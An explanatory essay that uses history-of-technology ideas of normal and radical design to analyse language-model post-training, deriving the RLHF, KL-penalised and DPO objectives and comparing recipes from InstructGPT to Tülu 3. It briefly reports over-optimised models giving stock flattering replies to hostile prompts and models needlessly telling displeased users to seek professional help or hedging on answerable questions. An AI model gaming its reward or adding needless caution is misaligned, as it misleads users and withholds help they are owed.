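# Pretraining plus Preference-Based Post-Training as a Normal Design for Language Models

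## What is a normal design, and how can one be recognised?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token is. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Developers build the model in two phases. In the first, pretraining, they run the network over a very large collection of text and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts the next token well. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any document, but it makes a poor assistant. A user who types a question may get more questions back, because text that opens with a question often continues with others.

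Post-training is all the training after pretraining that turns the base model into a usable assistant, reasoner or agent. It commonly starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second network that developers train on people's comparisons of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI makes the comparisons. For a sum or a piece of code, the score can come from a program that checks whether the answer is correct. A developer's recipe is the ordered list of stages, data and training methods that leads from the base model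 to the product.

Developers have published recipes of this general kind since at least 2022, and the names of the stages have changed little. The pipeline may be a settled design that people now improve but no longer question, or the stages may have changed so much that their names no longer describe them. Historians of technology have met the same difficulty with aero engines, cars and computers, and they have better terms for it than "mature" or "standard".

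### Normal and radical design

Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical research engineer turned historian, drew the main distinction in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). He called a design normal when the engineer knows from the start how the device works, what features it usually has, and that a device along those lines will probably do its job. He was extending an idea of the historian Edward Constant, whose book on the turbojet described "normal technology" as improving an accepted tradition or applying it under harder conditions. Constant modelled that phrase on Thomas Kuhn's "normal science", as Vincenti's *Engineering Knowledge, Type of Design, and Level of Hierarchy* (1992) acknowledges.

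A normal designer takes two things as given. The first is the operational principle, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for how a device achieves its purpose. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) describes it as the way components, each with its own function, combine into one overall operation. Van Gorp and Van de Poel, in *Deciding on Ethical Issues in Engineering Design*, illustrate it with two lamps that work on different principles. An incandescent bulb heats a tungsten wire until it gives off light. A fluorescent tube sends a current through gas, which makes mercury atoms emit ultraviolet light, and a powder on the glass turns that into visible light. Murmann and Frenken's *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs, technological innovations* (2006) retells the classic example, flight, from Vincenti. Would-be aviators had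 long tried to build flapping wings that would both lift the machine and push it along. In 1809 George Cayley proposed a fixed wing for lift and a motor for propulsion, and aeroplanes have worked that way ever since.

The other part is the normal configuration, the general shape and arrangement that designers agree best embodies the principle. Vincenti did not explicitly mention the material, but Van Gorp and Van de Poel include it because a change from steel to plastic often requires new knowledge and new tests.

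Before the turbojet, designers of aircraft engines took for granted that an engine would have pistons and burn petrol on a four-stroke cycle. Much of the layout was also settled, with cylinders in a ring if cooled by air or in straight banks if cooled by liquid, and valves of the usual type. The designer's task was to reduce weight and fuel consumption or increase power, which could be very hard. The people who started the turbojet could take almost none of this for granted. In radical design, as Vincenti describes it, the designer has never seen such a device, largely does not know how to arrange it or perhaps even how it will work, and cannot assume it will succeed. The designer therefore aims only for something that runs well enough to justify further development.

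Vincenti noted that normal design is neither routine nor static, and that the distinction is hard to draw at middle degrees of novelty. Normal design can, for example, produce large gains. *Cold numbers* (De Liso, Filatrella and colleagues, 2019) reports that the power of piston aircraft engines rose from 350 to 3,500 horsepower between the mid-1920s and the mid-1940s, while aircraft speeds rose from 200 to 400 miles an hour. *Scaling Trajectories in Civil Aircraft (1913-1997)* (Frenken and Leydesdorff, 2010) describes how Douglas doubled the speed of its airliners and multiplied their range and take-off weight by five between the DC-3 of 1936 and the DC-7 of 1956, by scaling up the engines, wings and fuselage. None of these gains needed a new principle. Fast progress alone therefore does not show whether a design is normal, and it would be easy to misjudge this with language models, which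 have also gained a great deal from size.

### A radical part in a normal whole

Vincenti sorted designs both by type and by their level in a hierarchy. The levels in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* run from the definition of a project, through the overall design and its major components, down to highly specific problems such as the profile of a wing. A design can therefore be radical at one level and normal at the level above.

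A normal design can include a new kind of component. The turbojet broke with earlier engines, but the aeroplane still got its lift from a fixed wing and its thrust from a separate device. Murmann and Frenken therefore put propeller planes and jets in one class, and helicopters, whose rotor provides both lift and thrust, in another. An unfamiliar design can also keep a standard component. A team at Delft University of Technology set out to design a family car at a third of the usual weight, and ended up with an unfamiliar floor, side panels and doors, but a standard engine.

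Murmann and Frenken conclude that a design can dominate at a higher level while nothing dominates below it. Their example comes from William Abernathy's history of the car industry, in which the internal combustion engine had beaten steam and electricity by 1902, but the V-8 became the prevailing arrangement of cylinders only in the 1930s. In 1915, car makers agreed on the type of engine but not on how to arrange its cylinders, so whether two cars had "the same" engine design depended on the level at which they were compared.

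They also propose identifying the parts that matter most by counting how many of the product's functions each part affects. They call this number the part's pleiotropy, a term from genetics. The higher it is, the greater the risk that a change which improves one function will damage others. Once makers have settled on these core parts, they concentrate further work on the periphery. In a language model, the next-token objective looks like a core part, since nearly everything the finished product can do depends on pretraining, while the example answers for one narrow task look peripheral. The reward is harder to place, because it affects tone, accuracy, refusals and reasoning, which should make it core, yet developers do change where it comes from.

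### When theory predicts failure

Constant wanted to explain why a few engineers gave up on piston engines while those engines still worked very well. Aerodynamics had become a mathematical science in the 1920s, and its researchers concluded that propellers would no longer work properly near the speed of sound, which is about 770 miles an hour at sea level and was roughly twice what aircraft could then reach. Frenken and Leydesdorff add that engineers foresaw steep rises in vibration and heat. Constant called this situation a presumptive anomaly, meaning that science gives engineers reason to think that a working design will fail under some future condition, or that a very different design would far outperform it. De Liso and colleagues quote him as writing, "No functional failure exists; an anomaly is presumed to exist".

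Such reasons can be wrong or premature. IBM worked from 1964 to 1983 on a computer made of superconducting parts, which was meant to be up to a hundred times faster. In the 1970s physicists warned that semiconductors were near a plateau, but IBM's project ended while ordinary chips kept improving. De Liso and colleagues raise the possibility that the threat of a superconducting rival pushed chip makers to improve their products.

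An argument about post-training can have the same form. Suppose that models will one day produce work that no human can judge, and that training on human judgements will then reward the wrong things. If this training works acceptably today, its predicted failure is a presumptive anomaly. That gives people a reason to look for another design, but not a reason to stop calling the present one normal, since piston engines remained a normal technology while theorists doubted their future.

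### Counting what prevails

A normal configuration depends on what designers believe, but management scholars have looked at what firms sell. Abernathy and James Utterback introduced the idea of a dominant design in 1978, based on a study of cars. In their account, a firm combines features that earlier products had introduced separately. The combination appeals to a broad class of buyers and takes a large share of the market, and competitors must copy it or leave. Firms then put less effort into new kinds of product and more into better ways of making the one they have.

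In 1990, Philip Anderson and Michael Tushman defined a dominant design as a single configuration, or a narrow range of them, that accounts for over 50 per cent of new product sales or new process installations and keeps a 50 per cent share for at least four years (quoted in Murmann and Frenken). They traced the cement industry from 1888 to 1980, glass from 1893 to 1980 and minicomputers from 1958 to 1982. Where patents did not play a large part, a single standard generally followed each technological breakthrough. The breakthrough itself never became the standard, and the standard lagged behind the best that was technically possible. Most of the technical progress they observed came in the unsettled periods. This fits poorly with the tenfold gain of the piston engine and is another reason not to infer too much from the pace of improvement.

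Airliners partly fit the pattern. Frenken and Leydesdorff compared the proportions of 143 civil aircraft and found that the DC-3 and the Boeing 707, the two usual candidates for a dominant design, at first shaped only their own makers' later models. Scaling across the industry increased sharply after re-engineered successors, the DC-4 and the Boeing 767, had appeared. If language models followed the same course, the first famous recipe would be unlikely to be the one that lasts.

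The 50 per cent rule is hard to apply to post-training. Customers buy models, or access to them, and developers do not always disclose the recipe behind a model, so any count has to rely on published recipes and will over-represent the more open developers. The rule's four-year period is also a problem, because there is room for little more than one such period between 2022 and late 2026. An arrangement that took over in 2024 could not yet have met the rule, however universal it had become. Anderson and Tushman themselves held that people can recognise a dominant design only in retrospect, and Murmann and Frenken warn that the choice of time scale can decide whether a scholar finds one.

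Dominance also doesn't show that a design is the best. Some of the scholars Murmann and Frenken review do argue that a design becomes dominant on technical merit, because it is the best compromise among the things users want. Others point to economies of scale, the advantage of using what everyone else uses, or deals between firms. The Japanese manufacturer JVC, for example, licensed its VHS video format widely and beat Sony's Betamax, which had reached the market first. Developers who share training software and data might likewise converge on a design because it is the easiest to adopt.

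A more basic objection is that a recipe is not a device. Vincenti separated design, which produces plans, from production, which turns plans into things, and a training recipe looks more like a plan for production. *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge* argues that methods are a distinct type of engineering knowledge, with a core of explicit how-to knowledge that Vincenti's categories do not capture. The objection is fair, but it does not seem decisive, since Anderson and Tushman's cases included process installations, such as cement kilns, as well as products. For a process, "configuration" has to mean which steps there are, in what order, and what each passes to the next. The closest equivalent to a material is probably the data.

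### The rules that come with a normal design

Van Gorp and Van de Poel noticed that engineers also settle questions of safety differently in the two kinds of design. Most products have what they call a regulative framework, which consists of the legislation, technical standards and certification rules that apply to a class of product, along with the official interpretations of them. It does not include informal rules or the rules of a single company. Van Gorp studied four design projects by observing the teams, reading their documents and interviewing the engineers.

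Two of the projects were normal. In one, engineers designed pipes and pressure vessels for chemical plants under the European Pressure Equipment Directive and its standards. Certifying organisations checked new designs, and approved designs received the CE mark. The engineers believed that a design that followed this framework would be safe. The framework still had gaps. The directive required a risk analysis but did not define which accidents to consider, so the engineers turned to company standards or asked the customer or the certifying body. The other project was an arched bridge over a canal in Amsterdam. The Dutch building decree and its standards prescribed the strength calculations in detail but did not cover misuse, so the engineers had to decide for themselves whether to stop people from climbing the arches, which were not very steep.

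The Delft car was one of the radical projects. It was to weigh no more than 400 kilograms, when a European family car weighed about 1,200. A car that light could not carry all the usual safety systems or do very well in the EuroNCAP crash tests, an important part of the framework for cars in Europe. The team rejected the tests because it held that they lead to heavy cars in which people feel safe, and that a good result does not guarantee protection in every crash, such as one into a tree. The team made its own norms instead. One was to choose the lighter of any two options. Another was that the driver should feel a little vulnerable, because members had noticed that they took more risks in modern cars than in an old Citroën.

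The last project was a lightweight trailer made of composite material, with a new system for loading and unloading. Its engineers took only the maximum weight and height from the existing rules, which were written for metal trailers. Some of the other rules no longer made sense. For example, a standard may refer to "the stress in the material", but the parts of a composite bear different stresses, so there is no single figure to calculate. The team relied on its experience with lightweight structures and defined a safe trailer as one that would not break. It neglected traffic safety, even though trucks run over and kill cyclists and pedestrians.

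Van Gorp and Van de Poel conclude that in normal design the framework brings in moral considerations even if individual engineers never think about them, and that the public can base its trust on this. In radical design, far more depends on the team. Parts of the framework still apply, especially its general aims, but specific rules often stop making sense, or the team rejects them. Van Gorp and Van de Poel do not treat radical design as less responsible, since the Delft team chose it partly on moral grounds. Their study covers only four projects, and the association between normal design and an established framework need not hold in a young industry, where designers could agree on a design years before any legislature or standards body regulated it.

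### Five tests

Five tests for the language-model pipeline follow from this literature.

1. Developers take the operational principle as given. A fair statement of it is that predicting text gives a model its knowledge and skills, and that training on judgements of its own answers then steers how it uses them. If post-training came to supply most of the skills itself, the statement would need revision.

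2. They take the arrangement as given. New recipes start from the same stages in the same order, and a developer who departs from them treats the departure as something to explain.

3. Most of the work is improvement within that principle and arrangement. The evidence lies in what developers change from one recipe to the next. How fast the scores rise is a poor guide, for the reasons above.

4. The results are predictable. Vincenti's normal designer expects the device to work before anyone has built it. A developer in the same position could say beforehand, with fair accuracy, what a given change to the data or the reward will do to the model.

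5. Accepted standards exist by which people outside the company can judge the result. A developer's own safety policy would not count under Van Gorp and Van de Poel's definition, however strict it was.

The first two tests matter most because they are Vincenti's definition. If a design fails the last test, the public lacks one of its usual grounds for trust, but that is only weak evidence that the design is radical. Market share, where anyone can estimate it, is evidence for the second test rather than a separate test.

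The answers may also differ with the level of description. The coarsest level is the overall layout, pretraining and then post-training. The next is the order of stages within post-training, and below that is the source of the reward, which may be human preferences, the judgements of an AI or a program that checks answers. A developer who replaces human judges with such a program changes the source of the reward but keeps the overall layout, and may also keep the order of stages.

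## How does preference-based post-training work?

Whether a new source of reward also means a new operational principle depends on how one states the principle. The recipe that later developers built on is a good place to look for it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a base model with up to 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), into an assistant called InstructGPT. Researchers had first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, and then on text summaries. Ouyang and colleagues applied it to the range of tasks OpenAI's customers requested, from brainstorming to rewriting.

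### The three steps of InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who did well on a screening test. Most of the prompts came from customers using OpenAI's web interface. The contractors had to write the earliest prompts themselves, because few people gave instructions to plain GPT-3.

The first step was supervised fine-tuning on example answers that the contractors wrote. The contractors also wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts in the training set.

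In the second step, OpenAI used 33,207 prompts to train the reward model. The contractors ranked four to nine of the language model's answers to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so the comparisons far outnumbered the prompts. The reward model was a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

The third step was reinforcement learning on 31,144 customer prompts, without human-written answers or rankings. The fine-tuned model generated 256,000 answers, about eight per prompt, and the reward model scored them. Developers can repeat the second and third steps using new comparisons of the improved model's answers, though in this case most comparisons were of answers from the first step's model.

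Contractors then compared the models' answers to prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training. They preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the models were the same size, they chose InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate.

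The comparison measured which answers people preferred on the kind of request OpenAI's customers made, so it doesn't show that the small model knew more than the large one. The same training made the models worse on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, and OpenAI recovered much of the loss only by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the third step.

The preferences also reflected a particular group of contractors, who came mostly from the United States and Southeast Asia, followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers, and agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. Those instructions may explain some of the model's odd habits. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged because they had told contractors to reward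 humility about what one knows.

### From examples to comparisons

The mathematics of the first step is the same as in pretraining. For each token of an example answer, the model computes a probability, and training minimises

SFT loss = −Σ log π(next token | prompt, answer so far)

where π stands for the model's probabilities and the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one at 0.9 adds only 0.11. Only the choice of text differs.

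*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the limits of imitation. Good example answers are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there is often no single correct answer. People also find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one.

To train a network on comparisons, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Suppose that answers A and B to the same prompt have rewards r(A) and r(B). The probability that an evaluator prefers A is then

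P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. A reward gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The reward model starts with poor scores and improves them by minimising

reward loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

averaged over the comparisons. If it scores A one point above B and the evaluator did choose A, the loss is 0.31. If the evaluator chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards each other and eventually past.

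These formulas use only the differences between rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the predicted choices, so a single score has no meaning until someone sets a zero point. OpenAI shifted its scores so that the example answers the contractors wrote had an average score of zero.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that the Bradley-Terry rule suited games between many players, but that it remains unclear why it should work for answers that are each compared with very few others. The rule also puts all evaluators on one scale. If half of them strongly prefer a blunt answer and the other half strongly prefer a gentle one, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is zero, the same as if nobody had a preference. OpenAI had little chance of noticing such splits because,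 to save money, it had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each.

Still, OpenAI's reward model predicted contractors' choices fairly well. When OpenAI trained it on four groups of contractors at a time, it predicted those groups' choices 72.4 per cent of the time and the remaining group's choices 69.6 per cent of the time. That is not far below the rate at which contractors agreed with one another.

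### The objective and its optimum

The third step could simply maximise the reward. The trouble is that the reward model is only an estimate, based on the kind of answer it saw in training. A language model that moves far from such answers may find text that scores highly for no good reason. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, for instance, found that overtrained models told users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a fixed copy of the model, the reference, which is normally the model as SFT left it. They maximise

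average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the reference. KL, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart their probabilities are. It is the average of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over answers y that the model in training gives to prompts x. It equals zero when the two models are identical and grows as the new model concentrates on answers the reference would rarely give. β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. According to Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the penalty keeps the model's answers within the range where the reward model is accurate and prevents the model from repeating one high-scoring answer. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with a β of 0.02 and, in the final version, an extra term for predicting pretraining text. When OpenAI tried raising β instead of adding that term, reward fell substantially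 and the test scores never fully recovered.

There are too many possible answers to compute the average over all of them, so OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that works from samples. The model answers a batch of prompts, and each answer's score is its reward minus the penalty. Another network estimates what score to expect. PPO then makes the tokens in better-than-expected answers more probable and those in worse-than-expected answers less probable, while limiting how much each update can change the model.

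PPO only approaches the best solution, but for this objective one can write the best solution down exactly. Take a single prompt and leave x out of the notation. The aim is to choose probabilities π(y) that maximise

Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))]

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation:

Σ π(y) × [log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − r(y)/β]

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the two terms combine into one:

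Σ π(y) × log{π(y) / [π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)]}

The expression in square brackets is a positive weight for each answer, but the weights do not add up to 1. Call their sum Z and divide each weight by it. The result is a proper set of probabilities:

π_best(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In these terms, the quantity to minimise equals KL(π ‖ π_best) − log Z. Only the KL term depends on π. It is never negative and equals zero only when π and π_best are the same, so π_best is the optimum. The optimal model's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

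Suppose that a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference model gives the first a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2, and their rewards are 0 and 1. Let β be 0.5, the value that Rafailov and colleagues used for summaries. The first answer's weight is then 0.8 × exp(0) = 0.8, and the second's is 0.2 × exp(1/0.5), or about 1.48. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.28, gives new probabilities of about 0.35 and 0.65. The table compares this optimum with keeping the reference probabilities and with always giving the second answer.

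| Probability of second answer | Average reward | KL from reference | Reward − 0.5 × KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (no change) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.65 (optimum) | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| 1.00 (always the second) | 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.20 |

At this value of β, raising the probability all the way to 1 is no better than leaving it unchanged. With a β of 2 the optimal probability would be only 0.29, and with a β of 0.1 it would exceed 0.999.

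The formula also limits what post-training can add, because it only reweights answers that the reference model can already produce. An answer with a probability of zero would stay at zero whatever its reward, but real models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero. An answer that the reference model gives once in a million attempts becomes as likely as all the others combined if its reward is about 7 points above theirs at a β of 0.5, or 1.4 points at a β of 0.1. With a weak enough penalty, reinforcement learning can therefore bring out behaviour that nobody would have seen in the reference model, and it is then hard to say whether the training has selected an ability or taught one.

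### The same objective without reinforcement learning

Running the third step is laborious. It involves several large networks at once, and the model has to keep writing new answers throughout. Rafailov and colleagues, at Stanford University, found that the formula for the optimum allows developers to skip it. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts by solving the formula for the reward:

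r(y) = β log(π_best(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

Any reward therefore corresponds to an optimal model, and one can read the reward off that model's probabilities, apart from the term with Z. That term would be ruinously expensive to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. When one subtracts, the term cancels. Putting what is left into the reward loss gives

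DPO loss = −log σ(β log[π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

This loss depends only on the probabilities that the two models give to two known answers. A developer can minimise it in the same way as the SFT loss, without training a reward model or sampling new text.

In the two-answer example, the second answer's term at the optimum is 0.5 × log(0.65/0.2), or 0.59, and the first answer's is 0.5 × log(0.35/0.8), or −0.41. The difference is 1, which equals the original reward gap.

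At the start of DPO training, the model equals the reference, so both terms are zero and the loss is the same as if each answer had a 50% chance of being preferred. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

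They compared the methods on models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of forum posts beat human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for PPO. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 per cent of the time. The models were small and the tasks few, and reinforcement learning remained in use after the result. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the statisticians' survey, judges that reinforcement learning methods still win out, although the alternatives are far simpler.

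PPO and DPO can produce different models even though they have the same objective. DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, which another model may have written, while PPO uses scores for new answers from the model being trained. The two are exactly equivalent only if evaluators choose as Bradley and Terry assumed and training reaches the optimum. Even so, in Vincenti's scheme DPO is a different configuration of the same principle. It replaces two of the three steps with one, but keeps the purpose of the training, the source of its signal and the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

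### An AI in place of the human judge

The formulas need pairs of answers, with either a label for the better answer or a probability that one is better than the other. A language model can supply the label or probability, so the evaluator doesn't have to be a person.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, wanted an assistant that was both helpful and harmless. They used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, but had a language model label the comparisons for harmlessness using 16 short principles they wrote. One was to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. For each comparison, the model received a conversation, two possible replies marked A and B, and a principle drawn at random. The probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" as its next token became the label. This produced 182,831 comparisons. Anthropic then mixed the two sets,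 trained one reward model on both, and ran reinforcement learning as before.

People still influenced harmlessness, but through a page of principles and what the judging model had absorbed from human writing, rather than through tens of thousands of separate choices that nobody could read through and summarise. Bai and colleagues add that ordinary RLHF had already moved partly in this direction, since its reward comes from a trained network and not directly from a person.

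Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tested how replacing human comparisons with an AI's affected the trained model. At Google, they trained one set of models on human comparisons and another on comparisons by PaLM 2, a Google language model, and then asked people to judge the results. On summaries, people preferred the human-trained model to the SFT model 73 per cent of the time and the AI-trained one 71 per cent of the time. When people compared the two directly, they preferred each equally often. In conversations designed to test harmlessness, raters found 88 per cent of the AI-trained model's replies harmless, against 76 per cent for the human-trained model and 64 per cent after SFT alone. Lee and colleagues estimated that the AI's labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. The AI judge's choice could depend on which answer came first, so they ran every comparison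 twice, once in each order, and averaged the results.

Lee and colleagues also tried a method they called direct-RLAIF, which does not train a reward model. During reinforcement learning, an ordinary language model rated each new answer from 1 to 10, and the rescaled rating was the reward. Raters preferred the resulting summaries to those of the SFT model 74 per cent of the time. When the same small judge was used both directly and to train a separate reward model, raters preferred the direct version 60 per cent of the time. One likely reason is that a reward model trained on early answers goes out of date as the language model changes, a problem that a general-purpose judge does not have.

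### What exactly is the principle?

Preference-based post-training trains a text predictor to produce outputs that a learned model of evaluators' preferences rates highly, while keeping the predictor close to its starting point. InstructGPT fits this description exactly. DPO fits if the learned model can be implicit in the language model's own probabilities, and Constitutional AI fits if the evaluators can be machines. Direct-RLAIF fits less well because nobody trained its judge on preferences for the task, though the judge arguably learned what people value from their writing.

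Broadly, post-training reinforces whatever outputs a grader scores highly. This definition doesn't require the grader to be learned or the model to stay close to its starting point.

The broad and narrow statements classify reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program does the grading, differently. Under the broad statement, RLVR is the same method with a new grader. Liu and colleagues take roughly this view when they list it among the extensions of RLHF. The view has some merit, since the cycle of sampling an answer, scoring it and adjusting the probabilities carries over. Under the narrow statement, RLVR works on a different principle, since a correct sum is correct whether or not any evaluator likes it. Lambert's comparison of RLHF with older reinforcement learning also suggests this. The older kind takes its reward from a fixed environment, while RLHF takes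 it from a learned model of preferences. On that view, a program that checks answers is a return to the older arrangement.

The choice of grader also affects how much a KL penalty is needed. The main reason for the penalty is that a learned reward becomes unreliable far from the answers it was trained on. A program that checks sums is just as accurate for strange answers as for familiar ones, so a developer who uses one has less reason to keep the model close to its starting point, and the two halves of the narrow statement may well disappear together. There are still other reasons for a penalty, such as keeping answers varied and limiting the harm if the program checks the wrong thing, but they might justify a much smaller one.

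The broad statement of the principle covers too much. It would include a controller that learns to balance a pole on a cart, a standard reinforcement learning exercise that has nothing to do with text. This is like saying that a tungsten bulb and a fluorescent tube share a principle because both turn electricity into light. Hardly any change to post-training could count as radical by that standard, so calling the design normal would tell us very little. The narrow statement, read strictly, makes it too easy to call a change radical, since a developer who only set β to zero would already have abandoned the principle.

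The version in the first of the five tests, in which training on judgements steers what pretraining has supplied, lies between them. A program's verdict can count as a judgement, so RLVR does not fail automatically. It fails if the evidence shows that the training supplies most of the skill instead of steering it. For InstructGPT, the evidence of steering is fairly clear. Pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing (one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day). The SFT model took 4.9 and the reinforcement learning 60, together less than 2 per cent of the pretraining figure. Computing is a crude measure of where a skill comes from, but it would be hard to describe the second phase as steering if it had used as much computing as the first.

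## What did developers share and what did they vary from 2022 to 2024?

InstructGPT came from one company, and a design is normal only if other developers also take it as given. Four recipes published from 2022 to 2024 show how far they did. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an assistant that Anthropic built at about the same time as InstructGPT. *Llama 2* (2023) and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) cover two generations of Meta's models. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a recipe that the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) applied to Meta's Llama 3.1 base models.

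The pipeline was probably a normal design in these years, if it ever was one. In his notes to a 2026 Interconnects interview, *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, *Tülu 3*'s first author, Nathan Lambert, wrote that the shape of post-training recipes had changed more in the last year than in the three before. All four models are now far behind the best, so their scores are useful here only as a record of what each stage did at the time.

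### Who wrote the example answers?

In 2022, Anthropic used context distillation instead of a supervised fine-tuning stage. Context distillation trains a model to behave as if a certain prompt were always in its context. Bai, Jones and colleagues called this closer to simple prompting and listed it among their differences from InstructGPT. They considered only three steps essential: collecting human feedback, training a preference model (their name for a reward model) on it, and reinforcement learning.

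The other three recipes include the stage, but people wrote less and less of its text. For Llama 2, Meta started with public instruction data, then replaced millions of those examples with 27,540 written by its own annotators. The team checked 180 examples and found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often about as good as the human ones, so it moved its annotation effort to preference comparisons.

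By Llama 3, models generated most of the examples. For each prompt, an earlier version of the model typically produced 10 to 30 answers, and a reward model picked the best one for the training set. Meta also generated over 2.7 million coding examples. Training its largest model, with 405 billion parameters, on its own output did not improve it and sometimes made it worse. Meta therefore checked the code in about a million of these examples with a parser and model-generated tests, and kept only what passed.

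For Tülu 3, Ai2 used 939,344 prompts in this stage. Many of the answers came from other developers' models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o for mathematics and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Python programs.

### Comparisons and reward models

All four developers trained on comparisons of answers. Anthropic's workers talked with the model and saw two replies at each turn. In half of the project they asked for help and chose the better reply, while in the other half they tried to provoke harm and chose the more harmful one. The second set of comparisons taught the models what to avoid but rarely showed how to answer a harmful request well. At one stage many of the models told users who expressed any displeasure to seek professional help.

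Anthropic collected about 162,000 comparisons. During the last 22,000, it retrained the preference model and the assistant roughly once a week for about five weeks, and had workers compare the newest assistant's answers to keep the preference model up to date. Bai, Jones and colleagues tested this approach by training two assistants on about 44,000 comparisons each. The first assistant's comparisons used only answers from the earliest model, while the second's also included answers from improved models. Workers preferred the second assistant, so including newer models' answers helped even without increasing the number of comparisons.

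Meta did the same with Llama 2 on a larger scale, collecting 1,418,091 comparisons in weekly batches. It trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because a single model had trouble learning both. Reinforcement learning used the safety score if someone had tagged the prompt as risky or if the score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Annotators also marked how much better the preferred answer was, and Meta changed the loss to require a larger score gap when the preference was clear. For Llama 3, Meta dropped that change because it helped little once there was more data, and went back to one reward model. It also asked annotators to edit the preferred answer, so some prompts had three ranked answers instead of two.

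In Tülu 3, GPT-4o made most of the 354,192 comparisons. Lambert and colleagues had tried five language models as judges on the same 10,000 prompts. The resulting models' average scores ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3, so the team chose GPT-4o largely for price and convenience.

### From preferences to a finished model

Like OpenAI, Anthropic used PPO with a KL penalty. Anthropic set the penalty weight to 0.001, a twentieth of OpenAI's, and Bai, Jones and colleagues suspected that the penalty might be unnecessary.

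Meta trained five successive versions of Llama 2 after SFT. Up to the fourth, it used only rejection sampling. In this method, the model answers each prompt several times, the reward model picks the best answer, and the model trains on that answer as if a person had written it. After that, Meta followed rejection sampling with PPO. The third version had become worse at rhyming poems because it had learned only from the second version's answers. Meta fixed this by adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data.

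Meta post-trained Llama 3 in six rounds. In each round it trained a reward model, used it only to select answers, fine-tuned on those answers and finished with DPO. Meta also tried PPO, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that DPO needed less computing and performed better, especially at following instructions. Ai2 also chose DPO. In its comparison, PPO took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about four hours on one. PPO's average score was slightly lower, though Ai2 had not tuned the reward model PPO used.

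Ai2 then added a stage that Lambert and colleagues named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They used 29,946 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with a checkable condition, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. A program gave 10 points for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. They kept the rest of the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, and trained with PPO.

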